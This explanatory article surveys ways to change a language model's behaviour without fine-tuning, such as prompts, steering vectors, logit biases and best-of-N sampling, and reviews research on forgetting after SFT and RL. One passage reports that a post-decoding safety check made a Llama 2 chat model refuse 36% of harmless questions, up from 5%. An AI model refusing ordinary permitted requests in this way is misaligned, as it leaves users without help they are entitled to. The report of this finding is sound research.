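# Changing a language model's behaviour without changing its weights: training-free alternatives to fine-tuning and how well they generalise

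## What does it mean to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers set during training. To make a finished model behave differently, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further and so changing its weights. They can also leave the weights alone and change how they run the model, by changing the text they give it, its internal signals, the odds of each next word, or which of its outputs they keep. Inference means running a trained model, so these techniques are called inference-time methods. A model whose weights stay fixed during adaptation is called a frozen model.

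Changing a model's behaviour without changing its weights is appealing partly because it costs less than fine-tuning and partly because it keeps the original model intact, whereas fine-tuning for one purpose can make a model worse at others. It is harder to tell whether the resulting behaviour also carries over better to new situations. Most of the evidence comes from openly downloadable models with 2 to 70 billion weights, so some of it may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

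The approach became popular with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it each task as text, with an instruction, typically 10 to 100 worked examples, and a new case to complete. GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned models of the time on a few benchmarks, without further training for any task. Researchers had already fed steering signals into an older kind of frozen language model in 2019, according to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026). Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues (2022) made the general case for leaving models frozen in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models*, arguing that fine-tuning was often unnecessary.

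### How a model produces text

A developer might want a chatbot to answer in formal French, whatever language the question is in. The model works from a context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. A typical step multiplies the incoming list h by a matrix of weights W and adds another list of weights, the bias b, to give Wh + b. The intermediate results are called activations, and they depend on the input, while the weights are the same for every question.

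At the end of the stack, each token in the model's vocabulary receives a score, its logit. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token | context) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

A sampler picks one token, the program appends it to the context, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*).

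Suppose the chatbot has only three possible opening words, with logits of 2 for "Hello", 1 for "Bonjour" and 0 for the casual "Salut". The formula gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Most samplers have a temperature setting and divide every logit by it before the conversion. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Hello" rises to 87%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches 100%.

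### Fine-tuning in brief

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. The developer would collect questions with good answers in formal French, and a training program would adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Many RL set-ups also penalise drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ that is zero when they are identical. One common RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each output relative to others sampled for the same question.

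The parent model is the model that fine-tuning starts from. It is also called a base model if it has had only pretraining, which is the initial training on a huge body of general text.

Both SFT and RL can use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Training leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and fits two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The layer then computes W₀x + BAx. For GPT-3, this cut the file that a developer must store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA still counts as fine-tuning because the developer can add BA to W₀ after training, which produces an ordinary model with different weights. The developer can recover W₀ by subtracting BA.

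### Four places to intervene

The context is the easiest place to start. The developer can write "answer in formal French, using *vous*", or add sample exchanges for the model to follow, which is called in-context learning (ICL). The context also includes the start of the model's reply, so the developer can write the opening words and let the model continue. This helps when instructions fail, which happens surprisingly often. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told a 32-billion-weight reasoning model to work through competition mathematics in French, and it nearly always reasoned in English. It used the target language much more often when they began its reasoning with a sentence in that language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports the same problem and uses the same remedy.

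Further inside the model, the developer can add a steering vector to the activations, a list of numbers that pushes them towards some behaviour. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, made a vector for each language from a set of sentences translated into all of them. For French, they averaged a model's activations over the French sentences and subtracted the average across all languages. Because the sentences mean the same thing in each language, the subtraction should cancel the content and leave what is specific to French. To get a French answer to a German question, they added the French vector minus the German one, scaled to a chosen strength.

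In one example, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) was asked in German which star is nearest to Earth and told to answer in French. Without steering it answered Proxima Centauri, in German, but with steering it replied in slightly clumsy French that it was the Sun, which happens to be correct. A second vector, built from formal sentences minus casual ones, could control how formal the reply is.

Another approach is to edit the logits and leave the activations alone. Adding 3 to the logit of "Bonjour" in the invented example raises its probability from 24% to 87%. Banning *tu*, the informal "you", would favour the formal *vous*, but it would also block the identical past participle of *taire*, "to keep silent". Welleck and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces accept a list of banned tokens or a bias on chosen ones, even when they don't expose the full probabilities. Subtler methods derive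 the adjustments from a second model.

The last option is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a scoring program, here one that checks for formal French, picks the best. This works only if at least one of the N answers is in formal French. If one answer in twenty is, 16 independent attempts include at least one such answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Researchers use the same idea to measure problem-solving. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a single sampled answer solves, and pass@k is the share that at least one of k answers solves.

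*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups methods more coarsely, by whether they act before, during or after decoding, which puts changes to activations and logits in the same category. Separating them is useful in practice because editing activations requires access to the model's internals, while applying a simple logit bias often does not.

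### Changing weights and training are separate matters

Whether a method is training-free is independent of whether it changes the model's weights. A method is training-free if it doesn't use gradient training, which calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the error and then adjusts the numbers to reduce it.

Some methods change a model's weights without using gradients. Merging averages the weights of several models, or adds to one model the difference between another model's weights and those of the model it was trained from. The models being merged have usually been fine-tuned, but merging them takes only arithmetic. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, converted a prompt into a weight edit. They ran a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights on the same examples with and without an instruction, and recorded how the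 instruction shifted the activations. They then solved for the change in weights that best reproduced the shift. Without the instruction, the edited model translated French words into English with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the original model with the instruction. The edit worked much less well for naming capital cities, where the edited model's accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 79.0% for the original with the instruction.

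A cruder edit deletes parts of a weight matrix. In *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) split weight matrices into components, ranked the components by size and removed the smaller ones from a single matrix. They used ordinary runs of the model to find promising candidate edits, then a fifth of each dataset to choose the final one, so the method avoids training but still needs labelled data. Across eight datasets, it raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, by 11.3 points on average.

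Soft prompts require training but leave the model's weights unchanged. The developer puts a short sequence of vectors, instead of written words, before the user's text, and training adjusts only those vectors. Levine and colleagues extended this with a small trained network that generates a new soft prompt for every input. With it, a frozen 7-billion-weight model averaged 61.9 on a large collection of language tasks, compared with 61.6 for an 11-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the same collection. The two models also differed in design and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

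Activation changes can also come from training. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), ReFT, LoFiT and JoLA all fit their interventions by minimising an ordinary fine-tuning loss. Sterz and colleagues tried both averaged vectors, which need no training, and a learned variant, which used 4,400 examples.

| | With gradient training | Without gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights change** | SFT, RL or LoRA on formal French answers | Merging with a French-speaking model; a weight edit computed from activations |
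| **Weights stay fixed** | A soft prompt or steering vector learned from formal French answers | A written instruction; an averaged steering vector; a logit bias; best-of-N sampling |

The line between the rows is partly a convention. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding a vector v with strength m to a layer's output, Wh + b, gives exactly what the layer would compute if its bias were b + mv, so a steering vector is an unsaved change of bias. An earlier proof, which Mazzawi and colleagues build on, shows that edits to a layer's weights can also reproduce the effect of a prompt, provided the edits differ from token to token. The frozen-model methods are still distinct in practice, since the stored weights stay the same and the change lasts only while someone applies it.

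### Three meanings of "generalise"

Researchers who report that one method generalises better than another may mean any of three things. The first is that the model keeps its old abilities. For example, a chatbot that learns formal French should still be able to do arithmetic. Forgetting is when the model gets something wrong after adaptation that it got right before. Backward transfer is the opposite, when the model gets something right that it used to get wrong, on a task outside the adaptation. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat keeping old abilities as a separate criterion, which they call specificity.

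They may instead mean that the new behaviour extends to cases the model has not seen. If all the developer's examples were letters to bank customers, an unseen case would be a letter to a new customer about a new overdraft. Or they may mean that the behaviour persists on inputs that differ in kind from the examples, such as a question about a programming error or a message in teenage slang. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution.

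A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, and there are reasons to expect trouble with both fine-tuning and training-free methods. Brown and colleagues worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset would pick up accidental patterns in it, then score well on the matching benchmark and badly elsewhere. Pan and colleagues argue that training-free methods may fail on unusual or deliberately hostile cases because they cannot draw on a large body of training examples. Both concerns can be valid, since the first is about how narrow the examples are and the second is about how few there are.

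### Reversible does not mean harmless

Removing the instruction, vector or logit bias from a frozen model restores its original behaviour. This needs no experiment to confirm, because the same weights compute the same probabilities from the same input. Levine and colleagues write, "A frozen LM will never suffer forgetfulness, since it remains unchanged." Fine-tuning can also be undone by loading a saved copy of the parent model, and LoRA makes the swap easy. Frozen-model methods are more convenient because one running model can apply the change to one request and skip it for the next.

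The guarantee also covers only the model with the intervention off, but people use it with the intervention on. Qi and colleagues' opening sentence raised the share of problems on which the 32-billion-weight model reasoned in the requested language from 46% to 98%, averaged over 11 languages. Accuracy on the same problems, from the AIME mathematics competition, fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Deleting the sentence restores the old accuracy, but that doesn't help someone who needs to read the reasoning in French. The effect on accuracy depended on difficulty, and on grade-school problems accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Training didn't remove the trade-off either, as accuracy also dropped when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model to reason in the right language.

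A method can do harm even if it doesn't change the activations or the logits. When Pan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding a safety check that they class as post-decoding raised the share of harmless questions refused from 5% to 36%.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of direct weight edits, LoRA and steering vectors in two models, of 7 and 9 billion weights. The target behaviour grew with strength before levelling off. With all three methods, the models' ability to write coherent, relevant text was highest when the intervention was close to zero and declined as it grew. Their explanation is that strong interventions move activations outside the range that the later layers learned to handle. Careful design can limit the damage. Sterz and colleagues largely preserved task accuracy where an earlier language-steering method had lost a good deal of it.

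## Does fine-tuning make a model worse at things it could already do?

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at some things it could already do, but the damage ranges from barely measurable to severe. Researchers described this problem, now known as catastrophic forgetting, in small neural networks in the 1980s. Early work on fine-tuned language models suggested that it was serious for them too. Luo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion weights and found that scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, fell by about 10%, and that larger models forgot more. Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the "alignment tax", the loss of older skills when developers train a model to behave as people prefer.

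More recent results are mixed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared widely used models with the models they were trained from and mostly found low or moderate losses. Other researchers still find large losses, especially after training on narrow material or in abilities that knowledge tests don't measure.

### Why average scores mislead

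Researchers have usually tested for forgetting by comparing a model's average score on a benchmark before and after training. But if a model forgets ten answers and learns ten others, its average stays the same. As Harmon and colleagues point out, knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore measure forgetting and backward transfer question by question:

F (forgetting) = share of questions that go from right to wrong

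BT (backward transfer) = share of questions that go from wrong to right

The change in average accuracy equals BT − F, so it can be close to zero even when both are large. For example, when Alibaba made a chat model from the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, one of its open models, F was 8.0% and BT was 8.9% after a correction for guessing. Average accuracy rose by only about a point, although roughly one answer in six had changed. That could matter to a lawyer or doctor who has learned to rely on a model for particular kinds of question.

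### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of the changes are luck. If a model tossed a coin on every yes-or-no question, a quarter of its answers would go from right to wrong between two sittings, with no change in what it knew. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. One guess in k is then lucky and the other k − 1 are wrong, so the share of lucky answers is the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1. Multiplying the lucky share before training by the error rate after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance alone:

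F_chance = [(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

The corrected forgetting is F minus F_chance, with negative results set to zero. The correction for backward transfer follows the same reasoning and has the same value.

Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70%, and the model gets no new questions right. F is 10%. The model got 20% of the questions wrong before training, which implies that lucky guesses made up another 20%/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after training gives an F_chance of 2%, so the corrected forgetting is 8%. (Harmon and colleagues put it at about 6% in their text, but their formula gives 8%.)

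The correction is probably too small. It treats guesses before and after training as independent, but if the model had to guess at a question before training, it probably still doesn't know the answer afterwards. Lucky answers will therefore turn into wrong ones more often than the overall error rate suggests. As a check, the researchers ran every test at least three times and built a second measure from questions on which pairs of runs agreed. The two measures correlated closely, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

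A model can only forget answers it knew. Under the same assumptions, a model with 80% accuracy on a four-option test actually knows about 73% of the answers, so its corrected forgetting can't exceed 73%.

### How much do common kinds of training make a model forget?

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to almost 30 combinations of model and training. Most used versions of Qwen2.5 or Meta's Llama 3.1, with 3 to 32 billion weights. The tests covered 12 benchmarks, spanning nearly 100 subjects, and six sets of maths problems that require a written answer. The researchers call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

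The table gives their overall figures, corrected for guessing. These figures exclude the maths problems with written answers, where the gains were much larger.

| Training | Models | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion weights | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1, 3 to 32 billion | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
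| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, 7 to 32 billion | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7 billion | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7 to 32 billion | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker, 7 to 32 billion | 2.9–12.6% | 5.3–9.7% |
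| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenMath2 and Nemotron code models, 7 to 14 billion | 14.9–28.8% | 4.2–6.7% |

Domain pretraining continues a model's pretraining on a large body of specialised text. Outside that specialism, the models tended to forget more than they gained. The maths model lost 20.0% on liberal arts exam questions, which cover subjects such as history, law and world religions.

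Instruction tuning turns a base model, which continues text, into one that responds to requests. Gains and losses from this tuning were roughly equal overall but occurred in different areas. The general Qwen2.5 models gained 16% to 19% in multiple-choice maths but lost 12% to 17% in the group labelled culture, where Llama lost 25%. Losses in the knowledge group reached 23%.

The "culture" and "knowledge" labels are broader than the tests they cover. The culture group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge group includes counting objects and a reading-comprehension test. In the liberal arts group, which covers a much wider range of facts, the same Qwen2.5 models lost only 5% to 9%. The results show losses on particular tasks, but they are weak evidence that instruction tuning erases cultural knowledge in general.

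Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, brought the largest gains when it started from a base model. QwQ, with 32 billion weights, newly solved 22.5% of the multiple-choice maths questions and 54.8% of the maths problems with written answers. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gained 28.9% in logic but lost 29.0% in culture. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which forgot a great deal in almost every subject. Its answers often ignored the prompt and sometimes contained random text in several languages.

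Part of the gain from training a base model to reason comes from teaching it to follow instructions, because a base model's answers often don't show everything it has already learned. Starting from an instruction-tuned model gives a cleaner test of what reasoning training adds. With small training sets, instruction-tuned models forgot little and didn't improve much, except in maths with written answers, where the 32-billion-weight models gained more than 30%.

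Results varied among models trained on large datasets. Intellect-2, trained with RL, barely changed, with 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on maths, showed 28.8% forgetting. Llama 3.1 actually knew an estimated 54.5% of the answers, so OpenMath2 got more than half of those wrong. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences.

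### Larger models and merged models

Larger models generally forgot less. Among the s1.1 models, forgetting fell from 7.7% with 7 billion weights to 3.9% with 32 billion. It also fell with size among the general instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, but by less.

The pattern is harder to see after pretraining on code, where forgetting was 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% as the models grew. But larger parent models also start with more knowledge, so they can lose more. As a share of the parent's actual knowledge, forgetting fell steadily, from about 13% in the smallest model to 9% in the largest. By contrast, an early study by Luo and colleagues found that larger models forget more, though it tested smaller models and a different kind of training.

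Merging a fine-tuned model with its parent is a possible remedy, but it didn't reliably keep the strengths of both when Harmon and colleagues tried it with three 7-billion-weight models. A merger of Qwen2.5 with its coding version had neither the general model's breadth nor the coding model's skill. Merging OpenThinker3 with its parent was worse, and the result often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer. Only the original OpenThinker improved, and only slightly.

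The likely reason is how far training had moved the weights. The change was 87% as large as the original weights for the coding model, about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 1.8% for OpenThinker. An average of two very different sets of weights need not behave like either. The researchers also merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier successes often combined eight or more.

### Larger losses after narrower training

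Training on a single small task can do more concentrated damage. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned every weight of two small models, Qwen3.5 (4 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), separately on each of seven tasks, including medical exam questions and yes-or-no reading questions. They tested the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated benchmarks, and 13 collapsed on at least one. Training Qwen3.5 on medical questions, for example, improved its answers to them but made it drastically worse at maths.

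In the same experiments, which included 126 comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its parent, the score rose by at least 3 points in 55 comparisons, fell by at least 3 points in 30, and changed by less than 3 points in 41. An average over all nine benchmarks could therefore hide a large loss in one ability, just as an average over questions can hide losses on individual questions.

Some losses don't show up in tests of knowledge. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal or medical material mixed with general examples. They tested what the models could do, how they behaved by default and how well they carried out instructions. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model did slightly better on two of the usual tests, with its score rising by 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU and by 0.7% on a test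 of following instructions. But its score on tasks in other languages fell by 16.4%.

Other models did worse. After SFT on the legal mixture, Llama models' scores, averaged over sizes, fell by as much as 29.4% in other languages, 13.5% in following instructions and 16.6% in keeping track of a conversation over several turns. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. The Llama models' answers also became much shorter and plainer. Scores for Gemma models, from Google, fell by 11.3% on tests of knowledge and skills, mostly in maths and code. Qwen models held up better on most measures, but not in other languages.

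Whether a change is harmful can depend on how the model is used. A law firm might prefer shorter answers but is unlikely to want a model that loses track of the conversation. Thede and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. DPO alone caused smaller losses than SFT. It also reversed some of the damage when applied after SFT, reducing the Llama models' loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

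Unlike Harmon and colleagues, they found that larger models were not generally safer to fine-tune, although larger models did better on a few measures, such as citing the right source.

### Does training on maths help or harm other abilities?

Developers often train models on maths because a program can check the answers, and they hope the models will also get better at reasoning about other things. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 20 open reasoning models, using three groups of benchmarks: maths, other kinds of reasoning such as science and programming, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions.

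The transfer score is a model's average relative gain on one of the other groups of tasks, divided by its relative gain in maths and multiplied by 100. A positive score means the model improved on that group too. Models trained with RL scored consistently higher than those trained with SFT, which often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

Because the public models differ in many ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained the 14-billion-weight base version of Qwen3 on maths questions alone. For SFT, they had a larger Qwen3 model write solutions and kept only those that reached the right answer. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded the model for correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks in each group.

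| Tasks | Parent model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The published average for RL on other reasoning is 60.0%, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

SFT and RL both improved the model's maths and, on average, its other reasoning. On the tasks that need little reasoning, SFT cut the average score by more than half, but RL raised it. On a test of following instructions, the score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after SFT, while the RL model scored 70.0%.

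The models' word choices show the same difference. When the researchers asked each model to write a resignation email, 14 tokens in the RL model's answer differed from the parent model's preferences, compared with 158 in the SFT model's. Those 158 included a string of words like "Hmm" and "Wait", a new habit from working through maths problems that the SFT model had carried into a task that didn't need it.

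These results don't show how much knowledge SFT destroyed. HaluEval, one of the four tests that need little reasoning, tests whether a model can judge, yes or no, if a text contains invented facts, so guessing should be right about half the time. The SFT model scored 2.3%, which suggests it usually failed to answer in the expected form. The parent scored only 35.7%, so it probably had the same problem less often. Some of RL's apparent improvement may therefore also come from answering in the expected form.

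The transfer measure is a ratio that can become very large when a model gains little in maths. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without extended reasoning, scored 742 for transfer to other reasoning, compared with 69 for the first. Its accuracy on those tasks was no better, and its ratio was higher only because it had improved much less at maths. The accuracies are therefore a safer guide than the ratio.

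Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw no systematic difference between SFT and RL among the public models they tested. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, one of the worst cases of forgetting, was trained with GRPO, an RL method. But the public models differ in parent model, size and training data, which could hide an advantage for RL. The controlled comparison is better evidence that the training method matters, but it covers only one parent model and one subject.

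### Why do the findings differ?

How much a model forgets depends partly on the breadth of its training data. Harmon and colleagues compared reasoning models trained on narrow data with those trained on a mixture, and found that the narrow group forgot more and gained less. The losses were greatest in subjects far from maths and code, such as culture and the liberal arts. Unlike narrow data, a broad mixture includes examples that exercise older skills, so training helps preserve them.

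However, training on broad data does not reliably prevent forgetting. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with the same amount of data from Tulu 3, a large general collection of instructions and answers. Some abilities suffered less, but others suffered more. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because half of the legal mixture was already general material, whereas Harmon and colleagues compared this sort of mixture with training almost entirely on maths or code. The amount of training also matters. The s1.1 and LIMO models improved mainly in maths, yet they forgot little because their training sets were small.

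The tests also differ. Harmon and colleagues mostly asked multiple-choice questions and took care to accept correct answers given in an awkward form. In one check, they used another language model to pick out the intended choice from each response. This reduced the apparent losses of the worst models but didn't change the overall trends. Huan and colleagues and Thede and colleagues gave more weight to conversation and following instructions. A model can retain as much knowledge as before and still do worse on those tests, as the 80-billion-weight legal model did in other languages.

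It is also hard to tell whether a model has lost an ability or has only become less likely to use it. For example, when Harmon and colleagues asked a fine-tuned coding model a plain question about an American president, it might put the answer inside computer code. Coding models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the prompt contained only a question and instructions, but much of the loss disappeared when the prompt also included worked examples showing the expected form. Other models trained on code answered with a number when the question called for a letter.

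Kotha and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuning skews how a model identifies the task in a prompt, but leaves its abilities largely in place. A repair experiment by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *HyperRepair*, offers some support. They took models that had become worse at general tasks after LoRA training, left the fine-tuned weights alone, and added a small network that corrects the model's final activations when a prompt is general. This raised the average general score of all six models in their main test, to 93.4% of the original models' level. The added network is about 0.13% of the model's size, so the recovery probably relied mostly on knowledge the fine-tuned model still had. This isn't proof, because the researchers had trained the repair system on general questions with answers.

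The measures F and BT can't distinguish a lost ability from one that is hard to reach, since they depend only on whether an answer was right. The distinction still matters in practice because a better prompt may bring back an ability that is hard to reach, as the worked examples did for the coding models. But most users ask plain questions, so an ability that appears only with a better prompt is of little use to them.

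## Why does fine-tuning cause forgetting, and can it be reduced?

Fine-tuning causes forgetting because ordinary training rewards a model only for doing the new task, so the changes to its weights can also damage its other abilities. Forgetting can be reduced because many sets of weights work equally well for a new task, and some of them leave old abilities almost unchanged. In the best results so far, researchers matched the new-task scores of ordinary fine-tuning with little or no average loss in other abilities. They disagree about why some training does less damage, and most of their experiments used models with no more than 8 billion weights.

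### The case that forgetting follows KL divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets depends on how far training moves its answers on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. If so, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability, and could limit it by choosing training that moves the answers as little as possible.

The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task, they made dozens of versions with SFT and with GRPO, varying the training settings so that they could compare models with similar new-task scores. They used GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the original model. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed. The SFT models' scores on those benchmarks fell,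 most sharply after training on maths. The researchers also tested SFT on models with 7 and 14 billion weights, using only the chemistry task, and these models too lost ability on other tasks as they improved at the new one.

To study the cause, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, and measures of change in the activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained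 71%.

For a more direct test in the small network, the researchers worked out which correct labels would change its answers least and used those labels for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with RL. This is good evidence that RL is not uniquely able to protect old abilities, and that SFT can protect them just as well with suitable training answers.

### A worked example

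KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over answers of P(answer) × ln[P(answer) / Q(answer)]

Suppose the original model gives acceptable answer A with probability 0.30, acceptable answer B with probability 0.10, and wrong answers otherwise. A developer fine-tunes it on examples that all use B, until it always answers B. Then:

KL(new‖original) = 1 × ln(1/0.10) = ln 10 = 2.30

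The developer could instead remove the wrong answers and keep A and B in their original proportions of three to one. The new model gives A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, so:

KL(new‖original) = 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) = ln 2.5 = 0.92

Both models are always correct, but the first has moved much further from the original. No model that is always correct can get below 0.92.

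RL tends to change the model less than SFT does because it trains the model on its own answers. At the start, the model produces A three times as often as B, and RL rewards both. SFT moves the model towards whichever answers the developer collected. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, RL ends at the model with the lowest KL(new‖original) among those that are always correct, but they acknowledge that real neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

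The proof and the example above use KL(new‖original), but the relationship the researchers found in their experiments uses KL(original‖new), averaged over questions from the new task. In the example, KL(original‖new) would be infinite for both new models, because they never give the wrong answers that the original gave 60% of the time. Real models don't reach a probability of exactly zero. If both new models kept a 1% chance of a wrong answer, and the one trained on B also kept a 1% chance of A, KL(original‖new) would be 3.25 for training on B and 2.09 for keeping the proportions. Training on B gives the larger value in both directions, and in the small network the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, with R² values of 0.96 and 0.93.

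### How well does the claim hold up?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. But the correlation between KL(original‖new) and forgetting was only 0.52.

That figure probably understates the relationship because it combines three tasks on which KL divergence has very different scales, reaching about 60 for instruction following and over 1,200 for an arithmetic puzzle. When the correlation is calculated separately for each task from the published figures, it is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and arithmetic. However, each correlation is based on only six results, and much of the pattern comes from GRPO, which always had both the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting. KL divergence was a poor predictor of whether SFT on a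 larger model's answers would cause more forgetting than SFT on the model's own earlier answers. In four of six comparisons, the version with the larger KL divergence forgot less.

In another test, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with six results for each combination of model and task.

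A third challenge comes from *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, in which Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on science questions. They searched for the model's circuit, the internal components it relied on to answer, but looked only at attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The original circuit contained 297 heads, about half of the model's heads. After SFT, the model's circuit still included 52% of them, compared with 68% after RL. The RL model also forgot less, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger.

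This shows that low KL divergence doesn't always go with low forgetting, but it isn't a direct test of the claim in *RL's Razor*. The researchers measured KL divergence on the old tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* measured it on the new one. They also applied RL to a model that had already been through SFT, so the model had more training in which to drift. Because they used chemistry questions to find the circuit, the result doesn't show that the components behind unrelated skills survived.

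KL divergence on the new task therefore seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting, especially when comparing RL with SFT, but it does not fully determine how much a model will forget. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on one task should damage another.

### Has the model lost the ability or stopped using it?

The explanation from Kotha and colleagues is that a fine-tuned model misjudges which task a prompt calls for but largely keeps its old abilities. In simplified form:

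P(correct) = sum over tasks of P(model treats the prompt as that task) × P(correct when it does)

Suppose a model recognises 95% of arithmetic questions as arithmetic and gets 90% of those right, so its accuracy is about 86%. After training on medical questions, it recognises only 20% of arithmetic questions as arithmetic and gets the rest wrong. Its accuracy falls to 18%, although it is as good at arithmetic as before.

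This account and the KL account can both be true, since a large shift on the new task might make the model misread other prompts. But Kotha and colleagues also predict that the old ability is still in the model. The clearest evidence would be recovering the ability by changing only the prompt, because the weights, and therefore the KL divergence on the new task, would stay the same. Researchers could also look for the old knowledge in the model's activations, or compare how much different old tasks suffer at the same KL divergence. If misreading is the cause, tasks whose prompts resemble the new training examples should suffer most.

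Restoring a skill by repairing a fine-tuned model is weaker evidence that the model kept the skill, unless the repair adds no information. For example, Abro and Tahir restored most of a fine-tuned model's lost maths skill, but their method puts back part of the original weights, so the skill may have come from those weights.

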